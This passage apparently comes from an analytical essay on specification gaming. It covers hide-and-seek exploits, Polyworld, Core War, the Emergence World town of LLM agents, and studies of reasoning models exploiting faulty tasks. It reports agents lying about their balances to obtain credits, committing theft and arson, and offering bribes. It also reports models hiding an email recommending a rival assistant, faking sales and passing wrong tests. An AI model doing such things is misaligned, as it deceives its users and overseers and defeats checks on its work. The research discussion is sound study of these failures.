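A rule preventing agents from grabbing the box they are standing on would probably have stopped box riding. Baker and colleagues instead kept the behaviour as one of their six stages, and the hiders learned to counter it by locking the boxes, although teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time. In their closing discussion, the researchers also list box riding among the unwanted behaviours caused by small inaccuracies in the environment. Because they treated it as both a success and a form of gaming, it is hard to classify as only one.

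They did close another gap. According to Dharna and colleagues, the arena had no edge in early versions, and hiders always won by running backwards for the whole game while holding a movable wall between themselves and the seekers. The technology site Packt Hub, summarising OpenAI's findings, says instead that hiders learned to run off with a box "in rare cases".

The researchers added walls around the arena to keep agents in, and a penalty of 10 to deter them from going too far outside it. How often such a penalty applies matters as much as its size. A hider earns −1 per step in view and +1 per step out of sight, so one that escaped by running outside would make up for a single penalty of 10 in five steps. If the penalty applied on every step outside, the hider would earn −9 per step and do better by staying in view.

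Hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at the right angle so that it went through the wall, where seekers could not reach it. MuJoCo, the physics engine, lets objects overlap slightly and then pushes them apart, which is probably how the ramps got through. This was a better defence than locking the ramps, because a seeker could still climb onto a box from a locked ramp. Dharna and colleagues report no fix, but in a simpler version of the arena, Baker and colleagues penalised agents both for leaving and for taking objects outside. Seekers also learned to launch themselves upwards by running at a ramp beside a wall at the right angle.

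In a variant of the game, seekers were frozen at the start but could still be pushed. Seekers earned 3 for each piece of food they collected, and hiders lost the same amount. Baker and colleagues hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the frozen seekers into a corner and walled them in with boxes. A penalty for hiders near the wall did not prevent this. When the researchers applied it throughout the game, the hiders stayed in the middle and pushed the seekers with a long box.

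Dharna and colleagues describe agents that exploited a gap between two pieces of software in the video game StarCraft II. Researchers were training the agents to control small armies, and the rewards rose because the agents learned to run out of the area where the training program controlled them. The game's built-in computer player, which was quite good, then took over and fought the battle for them. The researchers changed the code at the boundary to prevent this.

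OpenAI warned in its post on hide-and-seek that agents "quite often" find such ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine.

### Why competition keeps the search going

An agent with a fixed task has less to gain from further search as it approaches the best possible return. In hide-and-seek, each side succeeds only when the other fails. While the hiders sit in a sealed shelter, the seekers earn −1 on every step, but this rises to +1 if a hider comes into view, even by accident. Seekers therefore have the most to gain from a route the designers did not plan when the hiders have blocked every intended route.

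An agent with a fixed task maximises its expected return J(π), where π is its policy. A seeker maximises J(π, h), where h is the hiders' current policy. Each time the hiders improve, the seeker's existing policy earns a lower return, and the same happens to the hiders when the seekers improve. Baker told Quanta Magazine that a newly learned skill is like a beneficial mutation, which puts pressure on everyone else to adapt.

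The experiment fits this argument but doesn't test it. Baker and colleagues compared their agents with others rewarded for reaching unfamiliar states, but they measured how far agents and boxes moved, not how many gaps the agents found. Agents with fixed tasks also find loopholes, like the boat that circled for green blocks. A direct test would stop training the hiders once they had learned the ramp defence and train only the seekers for another 270 million games. The seekers might well learn to ride boxes anyway, since locked ramps are a hard problem regardless of who locked them. Even then, competition would have created that problem without anyone at OpenAI having to think of it.

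An exploit that the other team can't counter stops the search for new strategies. If hiders can run away forever behind a wall, the seekers earn −1 whatever they do, so they can't learn from their rewards which actions are better. A designer has to fix that kind of gap by hand. Box riding was different because the hiders could counter it with moves they already had.

### Polyworld's free births

A simulated world without forces or collisions can still have gaps in how it tracks resources. The best-known case comes from Polyworld, a simulated ecology in which small organisms with evolving neural networks eat, mate and fight. In the popular account, parents lost no energy by giving birth, so a species evolved that hardly moved and lived by eating its own young.

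In *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld*, Polyworld's designer, Larry Yaeger, confirms part of this. Organisms use energy for every action, including mating, and regain it by eating. But in early versions, parents did not have to give their offspring energy, so each newborn's supply was created from nothing. Colonies of what Yaeger calls "indolent cannibals" stayed in one place, mating with, killing and eating each other.

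Polyworld's rules for killing made eating a neighbour especially efficient. Each organism has two energy accounts, one for health and one for its value as food. Eating fills both and activity drains both, but an attack drains only health. When the victim's health reaches zero, it dies and its body becomes food worth whatever is left in the food account.

Suppose a newborn starts with 50 energy. Mating costs its parents 4 in total, killing it costs 6 and eating it costs 1. If they kill it immediately, the parents gain 50 − 4 − 6 − 1 = 39, and they can do it again. In general, let E be the newborn's energy, s the part its parents supply and c the cost of all the actions:

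gain = E − s − c

With s = 0, the cycle yields a net gain whenever E is larger than c. The parents lose 11 per cycle if they have to supply all 50, but still gain 9 if they have to supply only 30.

Yaeger made parents supply the energy, and the colonies shrank to occasional outbreaks near the corners of the world. He then tested the popular explanation by removing the food that dead organisms left behind. Colonies still evolved, and he concluded that their main benefit was a ready supply of mates, since two organisms have to overlap to mate.

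Even if food was not the main attraction, taking energy from parents at each birth could have greatly reduced the colonies by making the parents need more food. When births took no energy, organisms could breed constantly without that extra need. Once they had to eat more, a crowd that stayed in one place would soon run out of food. This is a guess, because Yaeger gives no figures for either change. Other organisms found mates by running around the edge of the world, where they also came across the bodies of earlier runners.

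The repaired rules may still have let parents gain a little energy by killing and eating their young. A dead organism leaves food worth its remaining energy "or a specifiable minimum". Suppose this minimum is 20, the parents give a newborn only 5, and the actions involved use 11. Killing and eating the newborn would then gain them 20 − 5 − 11 = 4. A gene sets the fraction of energy that parents give, so evolution could lower it as far as the designer's limits allow. Yaeger doesn't report that this happened. He did plot the difference between food energy entering and leaving the world, divided by their sum, which should settle near zero if inflow and outflow balance.

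### The closed-loop test

A general test for such leaks is to look for closed loops, which are sequences of legal actions, by one agent or several, that return everything except the agents' holdings to its earlier state. If the agents end up with more than they started with, and the extra didn't come from an intended source such as growing food, the rules have a leak.

The test also works when the resource is reward. The StarCraft researchers at first rewarded agents for damaging an enemy's health or shield, but some enemies' shields regenerate. Suppose an enemy has 40 points of each. Killing it earns 80 once, while wearing down the shield and waiting for it to recover earns 40 each time. Dharna and colleagues report that the agents learned to let their enemies recover.

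Leaks are harder to find when they depend on several rules that each look harmless. Consider a small village economy with four rules:

1. The shop sells wood for 4 credits a piece and buys it for 3.
2. The shop sells chairs for 13 credits and buys them for 11.
3. An agent can make a chair from three pieces of wood.
4. An agent whose chair breaks keeps two pieces of wood and receives 6 credits from an insurance fund.

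The designer tries the obvious round trips. An agent that buys wood for 12 credits, makes a chair and sells it for 11 loses 1. One that buys a chair for 13, breaks it and sells the wood for 6 + 6 = 12 also loses 1. One that buys wood, makes a chair, breaks it and sells the remaining wood neither gains nor loses credits.

The leak appears when the agent keeps the wood. It starts with three pieces, makes a chair and breaks it, which leaves it with two pieces and 6 credits. It then buys a third piece for 4 credits. The agent has three pieces again and 2 more credits than it started with, and it can repeat this until the fund is empty. If one agent made the chairs and another broke them, neither agent's record would show the whole loop.

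Trying out round trips can miss a loop like this. A more reliable method is to look for a fixed value for each good such that no legal action raises the total value of what the agents hold. Call the value of a piece of wood w and the value of a chair c, both in credits. The rules then require:

- w is between 3 and 4, and c is between 11 and 13, or trading with the shop would be a gain;
- c ≤ 3w, or making a chair would be a gain;
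- 2w + 6 ≤ c, or breaking one would be a gain.

The last two lines together give 2w + 6 ≤ 3w, so w must be at least 6. But the shop sells wood for 4, which limits w to at most 4. No values satisfy all the conditions, so some combination of actions is a leak. If the insurance pays k credits instead of 6, the same steps give k ≤ w ≤ 4. A payment of 4 is safe, with wood worth 4 and a chair worth 12.

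This applies the reasoning behind potential-based shaping to goods. If no single step can raise the total value, no loop of steps can either. The method needs a complete list of actions and their effects on every account, which a designer can write for a shop but not for a physics engine. It would not have revealed box riding, which left every account in balance.

### Programs that fight for memory

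In some simulations, the goal is to attack other programs' code. Victor Vyssotsky, Robert Morris and Douglas McIlroy created the first of these, Darwin, at Bell Labs in 1961. Players wrote small programs that used an umpire program to find and kill each other in the memory of an IBM 7090.

A program could protect up to 20 of its instructions. An opponent that probed a protected instruction handed control to that program. The smallest program that could both reproduce and kill had about 30 instructions, so roughly ten were always exposed. McIlroy wrote a 15-instruction program that couldn't reproduce but could protect every instruction, so no opponent could kill it. The players later lowered the limit on protected instructions.

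Darwin also had a rule against altering memory outside one's own program without the umpire's permission. The machine could not enforce this rule, so players read each other's code after each game to check for cheating. The contest ended within weeks, when Morris wrote a 44-instruction program that no one managed to beat. It learned where each enemy was vulnerable and passed this information on to its copies.

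Core War (1984) allows players to overwrite their opponents' code. Players write programs called warriors, and a simulator places them at random in a circular memory of typically 8,000 cells. Any warrior may read, change or run the instruction in any cell. Tierra's parasites, by contrast, could run a neighbour's code but not overwrite it. The warriors take turns, and a process that reaches an instruction called DAT stops. Warriors therefore scatter DATs through the memory, search for the enemy before attacking, or copy themselves to be harder to wipe out.

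Language models now write warriors too. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, started each run with one warrior and had GPT-4.1 mini write and modify others. The program kept the best warriors of each behavioural type, judged by how much memory they used and how many processes they started. In each round, it looked for a warrior that could beat the winners of earlier rounds. The fitness of warrior i in a battle of N warriors lasting T steps was

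Fᵢ = Σₜ (N/T) × Aᵢ(t) / Σⱼ Aⱼ(t)

where A is 1 for a warrior that is still running and 0 for one that has stopped. At each step, the survivors share N/T equally. If two warriors both last the whole battle, each scores 1. If one dies halfway through, it scores 0.5 and the survivor scores 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. The total can never exceed N, so no loop of actions can inflate it, and a warrior that wants more than an equal share has to outlast somebody.

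The researchers first ran a single round of evolution against each of 294 human-written warriors. Of these opponents, 96.3% lost to or drew with at least one evolved warrior. But the average evolved warrior won or drew against only 27.9% of them, which suggests that each had adapted to the opponent it trained against. Warriors that the model wrote without evolution beat 1.7% on average.

The researchers then ran many rounds from 96 different starting warriors. The later winners did better on average against human-written warriors they had never met, and one of them beat about 80%. Their behaviour also became more alike across runs, although their code did not. This is some evidence that changing opponents produce more robust strategies than a fixed opponent does. The comparison isn't clean, because each round started from the earlier winners and the later warriors had therefore also had more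 rounds of improvement.

An arms race can also go in circles, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. Kumar and colleagues counted 77% fewer such cycles when each new warrior faced up to ten earlier winners instead of only the latest. Adding earlier winners also weakens the pressure to respond to the newest strategy, because the newest opponent is then only one of up to ten. The earlier winners also never change, whereas both sides in hide-and-seek kept learning.

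The strategies that Kumar and colleagues describe are intended play within the rules. One of their warriors both copies itself and scatters DATs, and the most successful ones start many processes, so that an opponent has to stop them all. A warrior would be exploiting a fault in the simulator if it took two turns at once or prevented a death from being recorded. The narrow adaptation in the single-round test comes closer to gaming, if the designer wanted a generally strong warrior but rewarded beating one opponent.

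Kumar and colleagues say that the warriors' code cannot run outside the simulation because it is written for an artificial machine. This is true only if the simulator has no fault that a warrior could exploit. Core War is probably much safer than a physics engine, since a warrior can do little except read, change and run cells in one block of memory. Even so, the walls that the hide-and-seek researchers built to keep everything inside did not always do so.

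## Emergence World, a fifteen-day society under one set of rules

With more than 120 tools, the agents in Emergence World can do far more than a program in Core War. They can publish essays, amend a constitution, give away money or set fire to the library. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Emergence AI ran five copies of this simulated town for 15 days, each with ten agents. Four of the worlds each used a single model for all ten agents (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed the four models. All five worlds had the same roles, tools, starting conditions and rules on earning, talking, voting and dying.

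### What the agents could do and what they read

Each agent has a role, such as resource strategist or conflict mediator. It also keeps a record of events, a diary, and labels for its relationships with other agents.

An agent's energy runs down constantly, and the agent dies if its energy reaches zero. To recharge, it has to go home and pay in ComputeCredits, of which it starts with 3. New credits come from a recurring grant round at Victory Arch, where agents present their achievements and vote on who deserves the credits. Agents can also give each other credits or steal them.

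A proposal at the town hall passes when 70% of all agents support it, so in a town of ten its proposer needs the support of six others. Passed proposals can change the constitution, add a tool, or create or remove an agent. A separate language model, the Town Hall Administrator, carries them out.

Akkil and colleagues write that they prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding in the constitution, in notes in the system prompt, and in the tool descriptions, but the texts in their appendix contain fewer prohibitions than this suggests. None of the constitution's five original articles mentions any of these acts. The system prompt calls violence criminal and theft illegal. Only the description of the arson tool calls arson a crime, and it advises agents to use the tool "only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". None of the printed texts forbids lying,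 and elsewhere the paper classes deception among acts that break no explicit rule.

| Action | What the agents read | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Illegal and "not recommended" | Moves up to 10 credits, sends the thief home, reveals who did it |
| Arson | An "extreme criminal act" | Closes the building for four hours |
| Punching | Criminal, but also a way to gain influence | Damages the target |
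| Lying | No ban in the printed texts | Delivers the message |
| Recharging | Costs credits | Works only at home |

The bans on theft, arson and violence are stated rules. Agents can file a complaint with the police or propose a punishment, but the program imposes no automatic fine. It does enforce many other limits, such as where an agent must stand to use a tool. The rules also interact, since a thief takes the money its victim needs for energy, and an arsonist can keep a victim out of the only place where it can recharge.

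The prompt also gives agents reasons to break the rules. Besides energy, they have a need called influence, and the ways to replenish it include punching and intimidating others. The conflict mediator's role description recommends "physical confrontations", and the intelligence specialist's includes "take what you can". In the Grok world, the intelligence specialist punched the mediator within hours of the start. The mediator hit back with the words "punch the complacency out!", which echo its role description. The role descriptions probably raised the number of crimes, but they can't explain why the worlds differed, since every world used the same ones.

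The designers anticipated one kind of gaming. Agents can replenish their influence by writing blog posts, so another language model rejects posts that are too short, of poor quality or without a picture. Billboard notes also replenish influence, but Akkil and colleagues describe no similar check on them.

### How the five worlds ended

The crime figures below come from a blog post, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, and the rest from the paper.

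| World | Agents alive at the end | Recorded crimes | New constitutional articles | Blog and billboard posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 32 | 249 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 12 | 281 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 15 | 360 |
| Grok | 0 | 183 | 0 | 18 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 | 12 |

The Gemini world had far more crimes than the Grok world, but it also lasted much longer. Its ten agents committed about 4.6 crimes each per day over 15 days (150 agent-days). The Grok agents were all dead after about four days, and they committed crimes at about the same rate over at most 40 agent-days. Every Gemini agent survived, so the crime rate alone cannot explain why the Grok world collapsed. The paper does not break down the deaths by cause.

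The GPT-5-mini agents committed two crimes and were all dead within seven days. Emergence AI attributes the deaths to their failure to take the actions needed to survive. An agent had to produce something, present it at Victory Arch, win votes from its peers, and then go home and buy energy. Several of these steps depend on other agents, and the GPT-5-mini agents hardly worked together. They cast no votes on proposals, although the constitution called non-participation a violation of civic duty, and only 23.5% of the buildings were visited by three or more of them. If they also neglected the grant votes, no new credits came in and the ten agents had to live on the 30 they started with. The paper doesn't report their final balances, so they may also have died with unspent credits.

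Akkil and colleagues label this world "dysfunction without governance", a category they define as having an intact population. By their definitions, a world in which everyone died should count as a collapse.

The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour. The voting rule probably inflated this figure, which Emergence AI sees as a sign of rubber-stamping. A proposal passed automatically once six agents besides its author had voted for it. Suppose seven agents, including the author, support a proposal and three oppose it. The recorded vote is six to none (100% in favour) if the supporters vote first and voting then closes, but six to three (67%) if the opponents vote first. The Claude world averaged 5.7 votes per proposal, which is consistent with voting usually stopping at the sixth vote.

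In the mixed world, the agents passed a proposal to create a new member called Lux. The town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors spent several days preparing for its arrival, passing a welcome protocol and publishing a letter to Lux. No world gained a new agent, so the study offers no evidence on whether agents would create more agents to win votes.

### Two crime counts for the mixed world

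The blog post gives 352 crimes for the mixed world, but the paper's figures for individual agents add up to 237 (24 thefts, 55 arsons and 158 other violations).

The two counts may differ because they include different acts. The paper defines crimes as successful punches, thefts and arsons, while the project's GitHub page, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, also lists intimidation. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the 237 includes at least one act of intimidation. The paper lists three violations for a Claude agent called Kade and elsewhere describes them as one intimidation and two thefts.

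The lower count probably leaves out some arsons. It includes 28 by Flora, a Gemini agent, but another part of the paper says Flora set 56 fires. On day 10, Kade accused Flora of burning 27 buildings, and the paper reports another 12 fires on day 12. If Kade's number was right, Flora had passed 28 by then. But even if the count missed half of everyone's arsons, the total would rise only to 292. Neither the paper nor the company's other accounts explain the remaining difference.

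The paper and the post also differ on why crime in the mixed world levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that crime had reached saturation or that the agents began to restrain themselves. The post links the plateau to the deaths of seven agents. The deaths are the simpler explanation, because two agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations. Mira committed 102, or 43% of the total, before the others voted to remove it.

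### Pleading poverty with credits in hand

In the clearest exploit, which needed no criminal tool, an agent told several others that it had no credits and would shut down unless they sent it one, even though the program's ledger showed that it had credits to spend. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such messages in the Claude world, seven in the mixed world, four in the Grok world and three in the Gemini world. In the Grok world, the agent Mira had about 15 credits when it announced that its energy was at 0% and asked for a credit.

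Three rules together made this worthwhile. Suppose a peer values another agent's survival at 5 credits and believes the plea with probability p. Sending 1 credit is worthwhile if 5p > 1, so the peer gives whenever it thinks the plea has more than a 20% chance of being true. A liar who asks five peers and persuades two gains 2 credits. Changing any one of the three rules would remove most of this gain:

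- If running out of energy did not kill, the peer might value its help at only half a credit, and even a plea it fully believed would not be worth answering.
- If agents could not transfer credits, a sympathetic peer would have no way to help.
- If the program attached the sender's balance to the message, the peer would know that the plea was false.

The threat of death gives agents a reason to work, and transfers let them rescue each other. But an agent can make a false plea as easily as an honest one, and its peers can't tell the difference. If false pleas become common, peers stop believing any of them. In this example, they stop giving once false pleas outnumber honest ones by more than four to one, and agents that really are starving die.

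The agents may have been able to check each other's claims about credits, because the prompt template lists a "credit bracket" for each of the other residents. If the brackets were narrow, an agent with 15 credits could not easily pass for one with none. An agent that repeatedly announces its death but remains alive should also lose credibility.

Akkil and colleagues do not report how many credits the false pleas earned. Agents in the Claude world gave each other 0.81 credits per agent per day, or about 120 in total. If each of the 18 messages had earned 1 credit, together they would account for about 15% of that total.

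These false pleas fit the definition of specification gaming better than the thefts do. Transfers were meant to let agents help each other, and these agents got help they didn't need. Theft could bring in up to 10 credits at once, but the prompt described it as illegal and the victim always learned who did it. A false plea brought in less but had neither drawback. That may be why one world could have both the fewest crimes and the most false pleas. A model trained to avoid acts labelled as crimes would have avoided the theft tool, but the printed rules did not forbid lying about its balance.

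### How the audit cut 28 flags to 12

To find lies, Akkil and colleagues gave all 70,489 logged actions to another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in batches of 50. They then compared every action it flagged as deceptive with the ledger, the voting records and the action log.

| World | Flagged | Not deception | Impossible to check | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 0 | 0 | 18, plus 11 in declared experiments |
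| Mixed | 28 | 7 | 9 | 12 |
| Gemini | 16 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Seven of the mixed world's 28 flags were wrong. The classifier had labelled genuine offers to buy votes as lies. Across the worlds, it also flagged agents that truthfully reported a theft or an arson. Another nine of the mixed world's flags concerned claims such as "I rewrote the ledger". Agents had no tool for doing these things, and there was nothing to compare the claims with. The remaining 12 flags were seven false pleas and five other false statements. In one of those five, Flora announced that a constitutional article was active after the town had rejected it.

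A mismatch with the records does not always prove an intention to deceive. In another confirmed case, an agent wrote "1 CC sent" two seconds after its transfer had failed, but it may not have noticed the failure. The audit also lists the claim that Lux existed as misinformation. If the agent made that claim after the town hall had marked Lux's creation as implemented, it was repeating an official record. The breakdown by model also contains a small error, since it attributes ten of the 12 confirmed cases to Gemini agents and three to Grok agents, which makes 13.

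The Claude world had the most confirmed false pleas, at 18, but the classifier counted messages, so an agent that asked five peers for a credit produced five flags. By the paper's estimate, the world's 29 flags came from about six episodes. The Claude agents also survived the whole run, which gave them more time to send false pleas. Their rate was 0.12 per agent per day. The Grok world had only four false pleas, but its rate was at least 0.10, so the two worlds may not have differed in how often agents sent them.

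The other 11 Claude flags came from experiments in which agents deliberately spread a false claim to see how the town would respond. The agents had declared these experiments, and the town had passed a law that research claims must be testable. Akkil and colleagues leave open whether such lies should count as violations.

The counts are probably too low. The audit could check only the actions that the classifier had flagged, so it could not find harmful actions that went unflagged. The classifier received at most 300 characters of each action's details, and when a batch failed, the program recorded all 50 actions as harmless. The classifier may also have flagged too few actions in the Gemini world, since it is a Gemini model itself.

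The audit also found that agents often offered corrupt bargains but almost never completed them. The Grok agents offered to buy votes about 25 times and offered bribes five times. Across all worlds, two vote trades and no bribes went through. In one trade, agents swapped votes without any money, and in the other, the recipient publicly returned the credits. One likely reason is that no rule made either side keep its promise, so whoever paid or voted first risked getting nothing.

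### Three violations in 8,168 actions

Akkil and colleagues' most prominent claim, which they call normative drift, is that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. Emergence AI goes further, suggesting that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. The Claude agents committed no violations in their own world, but two Claude agents in the mixed world committed three in 8,168 actions.

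Kade committed all three violations on day 10. Flora had burned Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade confronted Flora with a list of these fires and then stole from Flora twice. The other Claude agent, Lovely, committed none.

Kade committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the Claude world and three in 4,122 actions in the mixed world. At the mixed-world rate, it would have had about a 26% chance of committing none in the Claude world if the three violations were independent, or about 64% if they are counted as one episode. The other nine agents in the Claude world also committed no violations, which strengthens the contrast, but none of them had a neighbour like Flora.

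Even if the difference is real, Kade may not have learned anything. It may have had the same policy all along, such as retaliating after repeated attacks, but a peaceful world would never have triggered it. The researchers could test for learning by removing Flora and seeing whether Kade then steals from agents that haven't harmed it.

Grok agents changed much more. They committed violations in 4.6% of their actions in their own world and 0.4% in the mixed one (ten in 2,277 actions). Akkil and colleagues suggest that a "low-violation majority" restrained them. They also write that the Claude agents lived among a "high-violation majority", although both descriptions refer to the same ten agents. The first description fits the figures better, since two agents committed 91% of the violations.

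The Grok comparison also covers different roles in each world. Grok had three of the ten roles in the mixed world, while the 4.6% covers all ten, including the mediator, whose instructions favour conflict. A fair comparison would use the same three roles in both worlds. Grok agents may also commit fewer violations in the mixed world because fewer of their neighbours retaliate. In the all-Grok world, one punch often led to a chain of threats and thefts.

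Some evidence suggests that the model matters more than the role. Kade, the risk researcher, committed violations in 0.07% of its actions when it ran on Claude and in 3.6% when it ran on Grok in the all-Grok world. But violation rates also varied among agents on the same model. In the mixed world, Flora, Mira and the mediator Anchor all ran on Gemini, and their rates were 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6%.

### Mira's vote for its own removal

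The press paid most attention to an agent called Mira. According to Emergence AI, Mira cast the decisive vote for its own removal after relations between the agents and the town's government had broken down. It wrote in its diary that the vote was "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". Every world had a Mira, but this one was almost certainly in the mixed world, because the Claude and Gemini worlds lost nobody and the GPT-5-mini agents never voted.

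ThePrint, an Indian news site, wrote that Mira had decided to "commit suicide" and described its dead body on the ground. *AI agents inevitably commit crimes in simulated worlds*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the Guardian's phrase "a kind of digital suicide". The OECD's incident database entry, *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026), calls it "self-deletion".

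Mira could not have deleted itself alone. ThePrint also quotes the Guardian's report that other agents had drafted an "agent removal act", and removal needed the support of 70% of the town. If all ten agents were still alive, that meant seven votes, so Mira's vote could be decisive only if six others also voted for removal. Mira's violations, around a hundred of them, gave the others an obvious reason to remove it.

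The log records that Mira voted for its own removal and what it wrote in its diary. The diary entry is weak evidence of a motive, because the same model wrote it for a character prompted to record its deepest convictions. Such a vote also isn't very unusual for a language model, as the votes in Rehm's fishery showed.

### What one run of each world can support

Emergence AI ran each configuration several times and reports that the broad outcomes were consistent, but every published figure comes from one run per world. It also used cheaper versions of the models to limit the cost of long runs. Akkil and colleagues therefore warn against using the results to rank models. Angelo (2026) ranks them in the headline of a Fortune article, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*. The forum post's title has a different problem, since ten Claude agents ran for 15 days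 without a recorded crime.

The evidence for the study's case for long runs is mixed. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* (September 2026) reports the researchers' view that the agents turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities, but five Grok agents had already committed violations by the end of the first day. Deception in the Claude world fits the argument better. The classifier flagged none there in the first nine days of the log, then flagged 29 actions over the next eight, all of which a one-week test would have missed.

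That delay also weakens the paper's suggestion that behaviour in the first week could predict how a world ends up. First-week behaviour may predict crime, where the worlds separated early, but not lying. The blog post makes nearly the opposite claim, that agent societies reach tipping points so suddenly that people monitoring them may step in too late. But crime in the Gemini world rose almost steadily until the end.

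Emergence AI also reports that agents showed an awareness of the simulation's limits that nobody had explicitly programmed. Its example is again Mira, which tested whether its billboard posts could influence the human operators. The prompt included a statement that the agents were AI agents, the name of the model they ran on, and a promise of secrets "in Emergence World and beyond". Mira's role was to run social experiments and spread strategic information. Its choice of the operators as subjects was unexpected, but much of the behaviour followed its instructions.

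The company concludes that future AI systems need "formally verified safety architectures", meaning limits in code that are proven to hold. The experiment did not test this, because all five worlds had the same enforced limits, and the designers deliberately left theft and arson possible to see what the agents would do. Written prohibitions failed badly in the Gemini and Grok worlds, while agents in the Claude world followed them for two weeks. The paper's stronger argument for such architectures comes from earlier theoretical work on the limits of training and filtering. A verified block on the theft tool would have stopped the thefts but none of the false pleas, because the agents making those pleas used only ordinary communication tools.

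As of early October 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated the study or reanalysed its logs. The paper promises the logs, but the GitHub page still listed the full record of tool calls as "coming soon". The page also announces a second season with Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2 Reasoning, GPT 5.4 and another mixed world. Emergence AI does not seem to have published results from it yet.

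## How designers close loopholes

Designers can close a loophole in several ways, all of which have limits. They can block a tool in the code, forbid agents to use the loophole, fine them for using it, or let them bind each other by contract. They can also change what agents are rewarded for, for example with difference rewards, if they can calculate the right reward.

| Remedy | What it costs | Where it fails |
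|---|---|---|
| Written ban | A sentence in the prompt | Agents ignore it, or find a loophole it doesn't mention |
| Penalty | Monitoring, and fines for innocent agents | The detector misses the breach, or the gain exceeds the expected fine |
| Contract between agents | Code that measures and pays, and often an unequal split | Agents sign deals that harm outsiders |
| Enforced limit | Flexibility | Agents misuse actions that remain legal |

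### Forbidding the exploit

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer, a skill they acquire largely through reinforcement learning. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measured how often such models exploit a faulty task, and whether an instruction stops them. They used eight settings:

- Customer service: the model can withhold the link for rating its work from angry customers.
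- Data entry: one task file is empty, and the model can invent an answer that passes an automatic check.
- Email assistant: the model can hide an email that recommends a better assistant.
- Sales: the model can reach its quota by recording an invalid sale.
- Coding, with easy and hard problems (two settings): one test expects a wrong result, and the model can write code that passes it anyway.
- Multiple choice (two settings): the prompt promises a high score for a wrong answer or an undesirable action.

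These are single-agent tasks, although another model plays the customers in one of them. They don't show how an agent behaves when its rivals cheat.

Grok 4 exploited the tasks most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. Reinforcement learning made exploits more common. In four pairs of open models, the version with this training exploited the tasks 32% to 170% more often than the version without it, so a rate of 20% would rise to between 26% and 54%. The average increase was 301% in the coding and data-entry tasks and 43% in the others. Part of the increase may reflect skill, because some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to exploit them.

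The researchers then tried two changes to the prompt. One let the model quit a task it could not solve, and they tested it in the three settings where the task was impossible. In data entry, the exploit rate fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7%. The option helped less in the coding tasks. Across the three settings, it sharply reduced exploits by OpenAI and xAI models, while the other models' rates stayed level or rose slightly.

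The other change was an explicit ban on the exploit. This lowered the exploit rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which rarely exploited anything to begin with. Invalid sales almost disappeared, but exploit rates on the coding tasks changed much less. Each ban described the exact loophole, and a designer who knows a loophole that well could often repair the task instead. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues expect weaker effects in practice, where nobody has a full list of exploits.

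Very low rates in two of the settings call for some caution. For customer service, the researchers take the rate at which a model withholds the link from angry customers, subtract the rate for friendly ones, and count a negative result as zero. With 100 conversations of each kind, a model that withheld the link at random half the time would still score about 3% on average. The email measure works the same way.

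A ban is so easy to add that a designer may as well include one, but it has an extra weakness when there are several agents. A model that obeys the ban loses only some of its score in a single-agent task, whereas in a market it also loses customers to rivals that ignore the ban. A designer who keeps the most profitable agents for the next round will then remove the obedient ones.

### Penalties and innocent agents

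Suppose breaking a rule gains an agent g, the designer detects a breach with probability p, and a detected breach costs the agent a fine of F. Breaking the rule is then worth g − pF on average, so the fine deters an agent that maximises its return if

pF > g

If a breach gains an agent 50 and the detection probability is 0.2, the fine has to exceed 250 to make breaches unprofitable on average. If the designer also takes back the gain from agents it catches, the expected value of a breach is (1 − p)g − pF, where p is the detection probability, g is the gain and F is the fine, so any fine above 200 is enough.

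Detectors also flag agents that have done nothing wrong. If an honest agent faces a probability q of a false alarm, it pays qF on average, and honesty is the better choice only if

(p − q)F > g

With q = 0.1 and the other numbers as before, the fine has to exceed 500. An honest agent then loses about 50 on average, as much as a cheat would expect to gain. A better detector, with p = 0.8 and the same rate of false alarms, lowers the required fine to about 72 and an honest agent's average loss to about 7. Improving the detector therefore harms honest agents less than raising the fine, though it may cost the designer more.

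False alarms matter most when cheating is rare. Suppose 10 agents out of 100 cheat, and the detector flags 80% of the cheating agents and 10% of the honest ones. It flags eight cheating agents and nine honest ones, so more than half of the fines go to honest agents.

### Sanctions in a simulated market

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared a written ban with real penalties in a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms run by language models sell two products, A and B. One firm has lower costs for A and the other has lower costs for B. The firms can't exchange messages, but they see past prices, quantities and profits, and they keep notes between rounds.

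The experiment follows an earlier one by Lin and colleagues, in which the price of each product started at $100 and dropped by 50 cents for every unit sold. Each firm could make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50. With these costs and prices, two competing firms would each produce about 47 units of their cheaper product and 27 of the other, and earn $1,444 per round. If each firm makes only its cheaper product, it produces 60 units and earns $1,800. Dividing the market therefore earns each firm an extra $356 per round and raises the price from about $63 to $70.

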